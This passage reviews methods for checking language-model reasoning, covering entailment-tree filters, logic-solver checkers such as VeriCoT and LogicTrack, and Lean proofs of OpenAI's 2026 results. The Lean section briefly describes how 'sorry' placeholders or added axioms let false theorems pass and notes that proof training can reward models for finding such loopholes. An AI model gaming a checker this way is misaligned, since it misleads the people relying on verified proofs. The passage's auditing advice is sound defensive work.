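Entailer and NELLIE both rely on models to judge steps, and those models learned from people who had little guidance on what to accept. In 2024, Nathaniel Weir, who led the work on NELLIE, returned to this problem with colleagues and built RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a labelled collection of about 1,000 decompositions. Each decomposition is a single branching of a tree, made up of a hypothesis and two or three premises that might together support it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the decompositions, about a quarter for school science questions and the rest for questions that combine facts from Wikipedia.

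Four of the researchers used a detailed rubric to rate the decompositions from 1 to 5 on each of the borrowed criteria of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. They took acceptability to mean factual truth and rated it only for the science questions, since few people know facts such as an actor's year of birth. They also added a score for redundancy, where a premise is redundant if the argument would be just as strong with only the other premises.

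Sufficiency is the overall verdict, and more than 30 written conditions connect it to the other ratings. A decomposition passes if it scores 4 or 5. A score of 4 allows an unnecessary third premise in an otherwise perfect argument, or a small gap that would not trouble an ordinary reader.

Only 27% of the decompositions passed. In 49% at least one premise was irrelevant, and in 36% at least one was redundant. Of those that the researchers rated for factual truth, 28% had a false premise. One that failed, slightly reworded, was about the Grand Canyon:

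```
Erosion is the best explanation of the Grand Canyon's width.   (hypothesis)
├── The canyon's landscape has changed, partly by widening.    (premise)
├── Erosion is one process that can change landscapes.         (premise)
└── The Grand Canyon is a landscape.                           (premise)
```

All three premises are true and the hypothesis is correct, so neither a fact-checker nor someone comparing the answer with a mark scheme would object. But the premises do not show that erosion widened this canyon, let alone that it explains the width better than the other processes in the question, such as folding and deposition. The third premise adds almost nothing. The decomposition scored 2 for sufficiency.

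This is the main objection to plain-language trees. A model can easily produce sentences that look like premises, and the layout makes them look like an argument. However, the 27% is not an estimate of how many finished trees are sound. Some of the decompositions argue for wrong answers, and none of those for science questions passed. Systems such as NELLIE also generate many proposals so that they can discard most of them. A redundant premise wastes a reader's time but doesn't make the step invalid, and the models that wrote the decompositions date from 2023. Still, the result shows that the soundness of finished trees depends heavily on how well the system filters proposals.

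It also casts doubt on the labels that earlier filters learned from. Before discussing their differences, Weir and colleagues' annotators agreed on 79% of items, compared with 70% for the arguments that crowdworkers had judged for Entailer and 61% for a later dataset written by GPT-3. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for the new labels, compared with 0.34 and 0.31. Part of the improvement may be due to the annotators, who had written the rubric and practised together, or to differences between the arguments in the three sets. Even these annotators disagreed about one item in five. Weir and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to slips, such as overlooking one of the conditions, but slips this frequent show that the rubric is hard to use, even for the people who wrote it.

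### A stricter filter

Weir and colleagues answered the objection by training a filter on the rubric. GPT-4 is too slow and expensive to judge the hundreds of steps in a search, so they had it label about 24,000 decompositions for each of the two kinds of question and trained smaller models to imitate it. On the science items, 68% of the steps that the best small model accepted met the rubric, compared with 55% for GPT-4, so almost a third of the steps it let through were still bad. It also accepted only 57% of the good steps, whereas GPT-4 accepted 90%. They prefer this trade because a bad step can undermine everything above it, while a search that loses a good step can often find another.

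They tested the filters in TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE that can also use long passages from Wikipedia as sources. They compared two versions that differed only in whether their filters had been trained on the rubric.

| Questions and source of facts | Correct answers without rubric training | Correct answers with rubric training | Tree score without | Tree score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, science facts | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
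| EntailmentBank, Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

The improvement in answers is more convincing than the improvement in trees, because the researchers could check the answers against known solutions. In the first row, the gain is about 22 of 340 questions. The tree score is GPT-4's rating of the weakest step in each tree, under the same rubric. The filters were trained to imitate GPT-4, so they would probably have raised this score even where GPT-4 was wrong. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.61 for science and 0.44 for HotpotQA, the Wikipedia-based questions. The trees probably did improve, but the table doesn't show how large the improvement would be under human ratings.

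### Turning a tree into one score

To choose between two answers, a system has to reduce each tree to a single number. Entailer multiplies its scores and NELLIE takes the lowest. Sanders and Van Durme (2025), in *BONSAI*, look more closely at this choice. Their system splits a claim into smaller claims until it can split them no further, and retrieves evidence for each leaf from text, images or video. A language model then gives the leaf a likelihood, starting from a rough estimate and adjusting it for each piece of evidence. If a claim H amounts to A and B together, probability theory gives

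P(H) = P(A | B) × P(B),

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B is true. Applying the rule at every branching multiplies the likelihoods of all the leaves.

This works against answers with many leaves. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to facts that are certain. A correct answer with eight such leaves scores 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, while a wrong answer with only two leaves, one at 0.95 and a doubtful one at 0.75, scores about 0.71. The correct answer scores lower because it states more of its premises, which is what advocates of trees want a model to do.

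Averaging the leaves corrects this, since the correct answer then scores 0.95 and the wrong one 0.85. But an average can hide a premise that is almost certainly false. A tree with seven leaves at 0.95 and one at 0.05 averages about 0.84, while the product is below 0.04. Taking the lowest score, as NELLIE does, would also expose the bad leaf, but it would give a tree with twenty slightly doubtful leaves the same score as a tree with one. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge the faults of both multiplying and averaging. They multiplied for science questions, where the options had similar numbers of leaves, and averaged for questions about television programmes, where the numbers differed.

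Bonsai answered 87.7% of a sample of EntailmentBank questions correctly, compared with 79.2% for TREEWISE. But it used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a different sample of questions, so the likelihoods may not explain the gain. Accuracy rose to 95.6% when GPT-4o read the leaves and their scores and picked the answer itself, a method that Sanders and Van Durme concede is less transparent. GPT-4o scored 96.0% without a tree on the larger set of exam questions that EntailmentBank draws on. As with Entailer, the tree made the answer easier to inspect but not more accurate.

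Each leaf in Bonsai's tree shows how well the evidence supports one small claim, but Bonsai doesn't guarantee that the small claims together entail the large one. Showing that they do is part of the purpose of an entailment tree. Sanders and Van Durme say that a tree with checked entailments may be better for science questions of this kind.

### Searching forwards from given facts

Better evidence that structure reduces invalid steps comes from puzzles that supply every fact and rule, so the premises can be taken as true. In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) work forwards through such puzzles with a program that starts from one of the given facts and prompts a language model for the rules that apply to it. The program then takes a single rule and prompts the model for the one conclusion that follows. It stores each new conclusion for use in every later branch, and stops when a conclusion confirms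 or contradicts the statement being tested.

When a rule has two conditions and the current fact meets only one, the program looks for a stored fact that meets the other and abandons the branch if there is none. This check is meant to prevent the error that Kazemi and colleagues found when PaLM applied a rule about things that are nice and green after establishing only that Charlie is green.

He and Roy read the proofs by hand and counted one as correct only if every step leading to the answer was valid. With GPT-4o on five sets of puzzles, 95.6% of LogicTree's proofs were correct, against 72.0% of ordinary chains of thought. Kazemi and colleagues' backward-chaining method reached 81.6%, and tree of thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning without sharing conclusions between them, reached 83.1%. On 100 puzzles examined more closely, the backward method was better than tree of thoughts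 at choosing relevant premises but made more mistakes drawing conclusions from them. He and Roy suggest that models find forward inference easier because most of the text they learn from goes from premises to conclusions.

LogicTree takes more steps than the other methods that explore forwards or write out their reasoning, which may explain some of its advantage over a single chain of thought. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, got about 88% of the proofs right without LogicTree's search. The puzzles are also much tidier than ordinary questions. LogicTree needs all its premises in advance, sorted into facts and rules, but a user who asks about quartz supplies none.

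All these systems still use a language model or a trained classifier to judge whether a step holds. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a model still writes a compact tree in plain language, but the method then translates each step into formal logic to test whether its conclusion follows from the premises directly below it.

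## The case for checking prose reasoning with a logic solver

*Prove What You Can* has the model write a proof tree, but a program can also translate and test the steps of ordinary prose. Advocates of this approach let the model reason in whatever way suits the question, then use a logic solver to check whether each step follows. The solver works only on formulas, so fluent wording does not affect its result. Language models still write the formulas and supply any premises that the prose leaves out.

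### How VeriCoT tests a chain

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker for chains of thought on subjects such as medicine and tax law. It keeps a growing set of established formulas, which is empty at the start, and takes the steps of the chain in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula that Z3 can read. It first uses only the symbols from earlier steps. If these are not enough, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
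2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the established ones. If so, VeriCoT marks the step as a contradiction.
3. If there is no contradiction, Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the established ones. If it does, VeriCoT adds it to the set and moves on.
4. If the formula neither contradicts the set nor follows from it, the language model proposes extra premises from the question, the documents or common sense, and translates them too. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the established formulas. If the step still does not follow, VeriCoT marks it as ungrounded.
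5. As an option, a second model judges the extra premises. It checks whether the source supports those that supposedly come from it, and whether those from common sense are acceptable.
6. VeriCoT records the verdict. A chain passes only if every step follows from one consistent set of premises.

Z3 runs both tests by searching for interpretations of the formulas. If it finds one that makes all the formulas true and another that makes only the new one false, the established formulas neither prove nor contradict the new one. The test for contradictions also protects later steps, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises and would therefore pass.

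### A worked example

In an example from Feng and colleagues, a document says that a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The model's chain has four steps, which become four formulas:

```
F1: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)
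F2: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
F3: ∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x))
F4: Qualifies(charlie)
```

The first step repeats the question, so VeriCoT takes the same formula from the question as a premise. The second step does not follow from the first, because "age" and "birthYear" are only names to Z3 and nothing yet connects them. The language model therefore adds a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth:

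P2: ∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

Since 2023 − 2005 is 18, F2 now follows. F3 states the rule for children aged 18 or younger, but the document states it for those under 21. VeriCoT adds the document's version as a premise, and F3 follows because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. F4 then follows from the first three steps. A user can check the argument by reading the three added premises in plain English, each labeled with its source, while Z3 checks the inferences.

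Feng and colleagues remark that if the second step had wrongly said "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would report it as inconsistent because P2 contradicts it. Feng and colleagues kept this remark in the version they published at a conference in 2026. However, P2 only limits Charlie's age from above. If he were 14, the premises and the claim would all be true, so there is no contradiction. If he were 17, the premises would be true and the claim false, so the claim does not follow either. The correct verdict on these formulas is that the claim has no support. To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would need a lower limit as well, such as

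∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1),

which makes Charlie at least 17.

This matters because VeriCoT rejects a contradiction at once but looks for premises to support an open claim. The language model could propose that Charlie skipped a few birthdays, or that he is at most 15. Either would be consistent with everything established so far. The second would make the step pass, and only the optional judge could then stop it. The final answer would not reveal the error, since a 15-year-old who lives with a parent also qualifies.

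### What a pass says about the answer

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 400 puzzles from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. ProofWriter supplies the facts and rules for each puzzle. The paper's "precision" is the share of passing chains that end in the right answer, so it does not measure how many steps are right. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

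| Questions | Chains that pass | Right answers among passing chains (precision) | Right answers among all chains | Right answers among failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | about 79% |

On the puzzles, a pass is a good sign that the answer is right. The evidence from the other two sets is weak, though Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor in general. Only about 86 BioASQ chains and 56 SARA chains passed, so the four- and eight-point gaps between passing and failing chains could easily be due to chance.

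In VeriCoT's defence, final-answer accuracy is a poor test of a method for checking steps. A perfect checker would reject a chain that reached the right answer through a bad step, but doing so would not improve its score in this table. Expert marks for each step would be a fairer test.

### Coverage and precision

A checking method's coverage is the share of explanations that it can process and accept. VeriCoT's coverage of the tax questions is only 15%, although the model answered 80% of them correctly. Some of the explanations that fail contain bad reasoning, but others are sound arguments that VeriCoT could not translate or complete. A user who trusted only the explanations that pass would have no usable explanation for 85% of the tax questions.

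Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, put proof assistants at one extreme of this trade-off and model judges at the other. Proof assistants offer certainty but cannot handle most problems, while model judges can score a much wider range of answers but their scores cannot be audited. Between these extremes, a stricter test usually accepts fewer chains, and a larger share of those it accepts are correct.

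Generated premises account for most of VeriCoT's coverage. When Feng and colleagues disabled premise generation, the share of passing chains fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People and models leave out whatever a reader already knows, such as how age relates to year of birth. A solver cannot supply these premises, and one missing premise is enough to fail a whole chain. Even in the puzzles, VeriCoT had to add that a mouse and a tiger are different animals.

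The added coverage lowered precision only slightly on the puzzles. A simpler method that translated steps without generating premises passed 10.0% of the chains with a precision of 96.1%. VeriCoT passed more than four times as many, with precision two percentage points lower. But each generated premise could be false. Depending on the set, a model judge accepted between 84% and 93% of the premises from common sense, and considered about a fifth of them unnecessary. VeriCoT therefore gains coverage partly by turning gaps in the logic into premises that a person or another model has to judge.

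*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) increases coverage by sending only some claims to the solver. A language model sorts the claims in an answer, sending those about mathematics, logic or time to Z3 and those that are vague, probabilistic or based on common sense to a panel of model judges. For each claim sent to Z3, the system writes three translations and uses the solver to test which are equivalent. It accepts a translation only if most of the three are equivalent.

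Both kinds of checker contributed to the results. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the full system correctly answered 30.5% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. Accuracy fell to 15.2% when the solver checked every claim, and to 13.2% when the judges did. On logic-grid puzzles, where few claims are vague, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 70.2% without the solver, but barely changed when the solver checked every claim.

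Combining Z3 proofs with judges' verdicts makes a pass harder to interpret. A claim that Z3 proves scores 1, a claim that the judges support scores 0.9, and an answer needs 0.75 overall to pass. An answer can therefore pass even if Z3 has proved none of its claims, as long as they do not contradict one another. The checks are also slow, taking 15 to 30 seconds per round for an answer with more than 20 claims, compared with about two seconds for an ordinary chain of thought.

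Coverage also depends on how well the model writes formulas. Singh and colleagues found that only about 30% of the formulas from a 20-billion-parameter model were grammatical, compared with more than 90% for larger models. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that further training makes models' use of solvers more reliable. However, a grammatical formula may still differ in meaning from the original sentence.

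### Repairing a chain that fails

VeriCoT can return its verdicts to the language model and prompt it for a new chain. This revision raised the share of passing chains to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but the share of right answers hardly changed, at 74.1%, 82.0% and 81.4%. Revision mostly made chains easier to verify. Three chains that Feng and colleagues print in full suggest why.

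The first is a puzzle in which the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. The model's chain included an unnecessary claim that no animal except the mouse eats anything, and VeriCoT marked that step as ungrounded. The claim in fact contradicts the puzzle, but VeriCoT missed this because it translates facts only when a step depends on them, and no step had depended on the fact about the rabbit. The revised chain is better because it omits the claim.

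In the second chain, about tax law, the model wrote that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. VeriCoT's formulas can't express a possibility, so VeriCoT marked the step as untranslatable. The model then deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The conclusion did not depend on the remark, but some readers would have wanted to see it.

The third chain is about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can be used to deliver drugs. One step was that these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and a later step was that they let through large therapeutic molecules. VeriCoT had added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, so it correctly reported a contradiction. The revised chain relies on one type of hemichannel, Cx43, which, according to the source, is permeable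 to large molecules, and it passed.

However, the printed formulas for the revised chain still limit every hemichannel to 1,000 daltons and still make large molecules heavier than that. Under the same formulas, Cx43 is a hemichannel, at least one Cx43 channel exists, and large molecules can enter it. These formulas can all be true only if no large molecules exist. Z3 finds them consistent because no premise requires any to exist. A consistency test can only show that the formulas fit some imaginable world, even if, as here, no biologist would accept it.

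Chains of thought that pass the solver's check are also slightly better training data than randomly chosen ones. Feng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on chains that had passed, and it answered 51.1% of the ProofWriter puzzles correctly, compared with 47.3% for the same model trained on randomly chosen chains.

### Types and units for arithmetic

Translation is easier for arithmetic word problems, because most of the steps are calculations. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, checks such steps with a type system instead of a logic solver. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text, and a type system has rules for which types each operation can take and produce:

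```
Extract-Number:  text → number
Compute-Add:     number × number → number
Therefore:       number → answer
```

The method draws on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming that proof assistants such as Lean also rely on. A proposition is treated as a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces a value of that type. For example, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any evidence for P into evidence for Q. Perrier argues that a well-typed chain is also evidence of faithfulness, which is separate from the validity of its steps.

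Numbers also have units, such as dollars or a plain count. A program may add two dollar amounts, but not a dollar amount and a count. In one of Perrier's examples, a raspberry bush has 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single fruit. GPT-5 writes the solution as a short program with three premises and two operations, 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. A checker turns the program into a reasoning graph, with a node for each value and operation and arrows from each operation's inputs to its result. The checker leaves out any step that breaks a rule.

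The solution must then pass an acceptance gate to count. The relaxed gate requires a path through the graph from the premises to the answer, with at least 30% of the steps meeting the conditions of their rules. The strict gate raises this share to 80%, requires correct units in at least 80% of the operations, and adds a test of numerical consistency. GPT-5 attempts each problem three times, and the system picks the most common answer among the accepted attempts. If no attempt is accepted, it gives no answer.

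Another example shows the limits of checking units. Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the problem asks for the total. The program mislabelled the 60 as a count, so 500 − 60 subtracted a count from dollars. The relaxed gate accepted the solution and the strict gate rejected it, although the arithmetic and the answer of $940 were right. If the program had labelled both numbers as dollars and added them, for an incorrect June total of $560, every unit would have been correct. The type rules can establish that an operation makes sense for its inputs, but not that the problem calls for it.

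Perrier tested the method on 199 school-level word problems from GSM8K. Under the relaxed gate, 87.2% of accepted attempts were right, compared with 40.9% of rejected ones, so the gate is good at separating reliable solutions from doubtful ones. The strict gate raised precision to 91.6%, but it rejected 72 attempts that the relaxed gate had accepted, and 40 of those were right. The system answered 69.8% of the problems correctly with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one, largely because the strict gate left more problems unanswered.

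Perrier compares these scores with a baseline of 19.6%, from GPT-5 answering without any reasoning, and reports a gain of 50 percentage points for the relaxed gate. Certification cannot explain all of this gain, because GPT-5 was right in 762 of 1,200 attempts (63.5%) when it wrote out its calculations, counting both accepted and rejected attempts. Perrier also mentions that GPT-5's outputs were often cut short, which may have lowered some of the scores.

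It is hard to say exactly how much the gate added. Three attempts at 199 problems make 597, so the total of 1,200 must include other attempts. Perrier reports that a vote among all attempts, without the gate, was right for only 35.7% of the problems. If that vote was among three attempts per problem, at most 57% of the attempts can have been right (all three where the vote succeeded and one in three elsewhere), so the 63.5% and the 35.7% cannot describe the same set of attempts. The gap between accepted and rejected attempts is more convincing because it comes from a single count.

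### Checking each step as the model writes it

VeriCoT checks a chain only after it is complete, when an early mistake may already have affected every later step. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it. The model must divide each step into the premises it uses, any background knowledge it assumes and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts into formulas, and Z3 tests the conclusion before the model can continue.

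LogicTrack gives each step the score

λ × P + (1 − λ) × V,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. P is 1 if the premises come from the question or are acceptable background knowledge and do not contradict one another, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises. It is 0 if the premises contradict the conclusion or if the translation keeps failing, and somewhere in between if Z3 can't settle the matter. A step needs a score of at least 0.8, and the average over the chain so far must be at least 0.5. With λ at 0.5, for example, a step with good premises and a V of 0.5 would score 0.75, and the model would have to write it again.

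The model gets a short account of what went wrong and tries again from the same point. If two new attempts also fail, LogicTrack accepts the version with the highest score, because otherwise the chain would never end. A finished chain may therefore contain steps that failed the check.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models, most of them small, on eight sets of questions. With LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini gave a right answer with every step verified for 46.6% of questions, up from 21.5% without it. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this share rose from 9.2% to 32.8%. Accuracy improved much less, from 70.7% to 78.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 55.1% to 56.8% for Llama. LogicTrack makes the model rewrite steps that fail the same kind of check used to measure verified steps, so a large rise in verified answers was to be expected. The rise could reflect better reasoning or wording that is easier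 to translate into logic.

The results also varied between models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share of steps that failed verification rose on three of the eight sets, including the tax questions, where it went from 55% to 68%.

An experiment on the tax questions tested the two parts of the score, the premises and the solver's verdict, separately and together. GPT-4o-mini answered 60.3% of the questions correctly without LogicTrack, 71.0% when only the premises counted, and 73.2% when either the verdict alone or both parts counted. For Llama, checking only the premises gave slightly better accuracy than either method that used the verdict. Most of the improvement in answers therefore didn't require a test of validity. The solver mainly affected the reasoning steps. With GPT-4o-mini, 37% of steps failed verification when only the premises counted, compared with 11% when both parts did.

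Hu and colleagues also used LogicTrack's records to train three of the models to correct themselves without a solver. The training examples included a rejected step, a special marker for going back, and the corrected continuation. In one puzzle with invented words, Alex is a tumpus, and rules lead from tumpuses through zumpuses to yumpuses, which are not cold. A trained model first wrote that zumpuses are dull and so cannot be cold, which gave the right conclusion for an irrelevant reason. It then produced the marker and followed the rules to yumpuses.

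Llama's accuracy rose to 68.1% after this training, above the 56.8% it reached with the solver. But averaged over the eight sets, about 43% of its steps still failed the check, compared with 42% before training and 19% with LogicTrack running.

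## The case for formal proofs in a proof assistant

Checkers such as VeriCoT can pass a bad step if they mistranslate it. Advocates of formal proof want the model itself to write the steps in a formal language. People then only have to check that the result and the definitions it depends on mean what they should. A badly written step does little harm, because the proof assistant rejects the proof. In 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results with proofs in the proof assistant Lean, and hundreds more with only prose proofs.

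### How Lean checks a proof

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof in Lean is a term, meaning an expression, whose type is the statement it proves. To check the proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. The quartz argument looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem quartz_splits (Thing : Type) (Quartz Prism Splits : Thing → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Prism x → Splits x)
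    (h2 : ∀ x, Quartz x → Prism x) :
    ∀ x, Quartz x → Splits x :=
  fun x q => h1 x (h2 x q)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, in which h1 and h2 are the two premises. The last line is the proof, a function that takes any object x and a proof q that x is a quartz. Premise h2 turns q into a proof that x is a prism, and h1 turns that into a proof that x splits light.

Now suppose that the last line leaves out h2:

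```
  fun x q => h1 x q
```

Lean rejects this version because h1 needs a proof that x is a prism, and q proves only that x is a quartz. A cooperative reader might miss the same omission in the prose version.

People rarely write long terms by hand and instead use tactics, commands that build part of a term automatically. In slides about Lean, its creator Leonardo de Moura compares tactics to moves in a game where the player can see what is left to prove. A tactic may have a bug, and a model may use it badly, but neither matters if the kernel checks the finished term correctly. The kernel can have bugs too, but it is small and so easier to inspect. Programmers have also written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

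Like a logic solver, Lean accepts the first version of the quartz proof even though h2 is false. In mathematics, however, the author can also prove the premises, all the way down to definitions and a few axioms, so a complete formal proof justifies both the premises and the steps. A claim about minerals or tax law cannot be fully proved this way because its premises depend on facts outside the formal system.

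### Placeholders and added axioms

Lean lets people write the word "sorry" where a proof is missing. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces it with a theorem that 2 equals 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The placeholder is useful for sketching a long proof and filling in the gaps later. Lean gives a warning but still processes the file, even if the theorem is false, such as 2 = 3.

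An added axiom is harder to spot than a doubtful premise such as h2, because the premise appears in the statement of the theorem, while the axiom may be in a different file. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one, for example by writing `axiom shortcut : 2 = 3`. Lean gives no warning, and every statement then has a proof, because anything follows from a contradiction. Lean has a command that lists all the axioms a theorem depends on, and any use of "sorry" shows up there too. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so a reader should ask about any others. This check is especially important for proofs by AI models, since training that rewards a model for getting proofs accepted also rewards it for finding loopholes.

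### Errors that a checker exposes

Lean has a large library and many tactics, so a model that reasons well may still fail to write a Lean proof because it knows too little about Lean. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoided this problem by using a proof language called NDL, which is small enough to explain in a short prompt. They tested 24 models on writing proofs, checking them and filling gaps in them, using 15 tasks, most of them in NDL. The NDL problems combine letters with words such as "and", "or" and "not", so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

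NDL's checker records every formula that a proof has assumed or established so far, and each step has to follow from that record by a named rule. This exposes any use of a formula that the proof never established. Such a checker would have stopped PaLM's argument about Charlie at the step that took for granted that he is nice. It also rejects steps that apply a rule to the wrong kind of formula. For example, the rule that derives "A" from "A and B" does not allow a proof to go from "the fault is in the pump or the valve" to "the fault is in the pump".

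A strict checker also rejects proofs for trivial reasons. In the simplest writing task, each model wrote proofs for 400 problems, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou graded them with two checkers. The strict one enforced every rule of the language. The tolerant one repaired small slips, such as a missing bracket or "B and A" in place of "A and B", but still rejected conclusions that did not follow.

| Model | Proofs accepted by the strict checker | Proofs accepted by the tolerant checker |
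|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% |

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct strategy in prose and then made a mistake near the start of the formal proof. One assumption had the form p & q & r, which NDL parses as p & (q & r). Gemini applied the rule for taking the left part, which gives p, but wrote p & q. p & q follows from the assumption, but not by that rule alone. Across all 24 models, the tolerant checker's acceptance rate was 19 percentage points higher on average, so a rejection by a strict checker is weak evidence of bad reasoning. In Lean, a model can read the error message and try again, so a slip like Gemini's need only delay the proof.

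Other rejected proofs contained real logical errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote invalid steps that the same models rejected when shown the inference on its own. This is a good argument for an outside checker, since recognising a bad step did not stop the models from writing it. But it also suggests that a model could catch some of its own errors on a second look, without a formal language. The problems in this task were easy, with a median of three letters, and no model could solve the hardest tasks in the collection.

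### First Proof

Research mathematics gives a better idea of what formal checking adds, because even experts find proofs written in prose hard to check. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems as a public test of AI called First Proof, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts on 14 February.

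Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five of the attempts as having a high chance of being correct. The company had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The proof therefore contained a hidden error that its first readers missed, even though they had every reason to look for one. OpenAI had also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, so even the successful attempts took a lot of expert reading.

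### The ten results of August

Mathematicians could have avoided such doubts by writing formal proofs, but Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that this was extremely tedious until very recently. Models have made it much easier. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the 249-page manuscript came with a Lean certificate for each result. A certificate is code that contains the formal statement of a result and a proof that anyone can run through Lean again. OpenAI's model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscript with its help, and the model then formalized the results. This last step is autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language.

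Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, note that OpenAI's records list no uses of "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, in the proofs of the main results, so the ten formal statements are proved. The prose has to be checked separately, and Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 reports and notes by people who had examined it. No confirmed error in a main result still stands.

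The 18 documents are not 18 independent checks of the whole manuscript. Three of the ten chapters had only one report, and some reviewers took difficult parts of the argument on trust. For example, one reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.604, and got the same value, but did not work through every estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki also organised the project and wrote some of the reviews.

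The reviewers had most trouble with Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about volumes. One asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several passages were too compressed to check independently. Neither found a mistake. If the prose were the only proof, the result would remain in some doubt until someone filled in those passages. The certificate establishes the inequality, so the remaining question is whether the manuscript explains it well enough for a person to follow.

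Chapter 6 shows that a reader can also find an error that isn't there. It deals with players who play n copies of a game at once. One lemma uses the condition

(1 / (n − |D|)) × Σ P(not Wᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum is over every game i outside the set D. Wᵢ means that the players win game i, and W_D that they win all the games in D. The condition is that, if they have won the games in D, their average chance of losing one of the others is greater than δ. The manuscript writes "not Wᵢ" as Wᵢ with a bar over it.

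In an early audit, Sienicki and Sienicki objected that the condition was reversed, since it seemed to be about winning. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset manuscript, because PDF text extraction had dropped the bar from the formula. Their reasoning about the altered formula was sound and could have supported a counterexample. A certificate offers some protection against such false alarms. Lean had already accepted a proof of the chapter's main result, so a real mistake in the lemma would have been a fault in the prose proof and would not have cast doubt on the result.

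Later research also supports Chapter 7's theorem that even a rough answer to the closest vector problem is hard to find. The problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. In n dimensions, the original theorem covers answers up to n^(1/400) times as far away as the best one. Sienicki and Sienicki report that another researcher has raised this factor to nearly n^(1/8). This stronger theorem implies the original if both use the same definitions. Lean had already checked the original proof, so the later work is perhaps most useful as a sign that mathematicians understand the theorem in the same way and can build on it.

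### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, many of them without Lean proofs. It withdrew three the next day, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Retraction Watch, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation.

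None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. It is unclear whether any of the 14 revised papers had one. A formalized paper could still need some of those revisions, because Lean does not check citations or wording.

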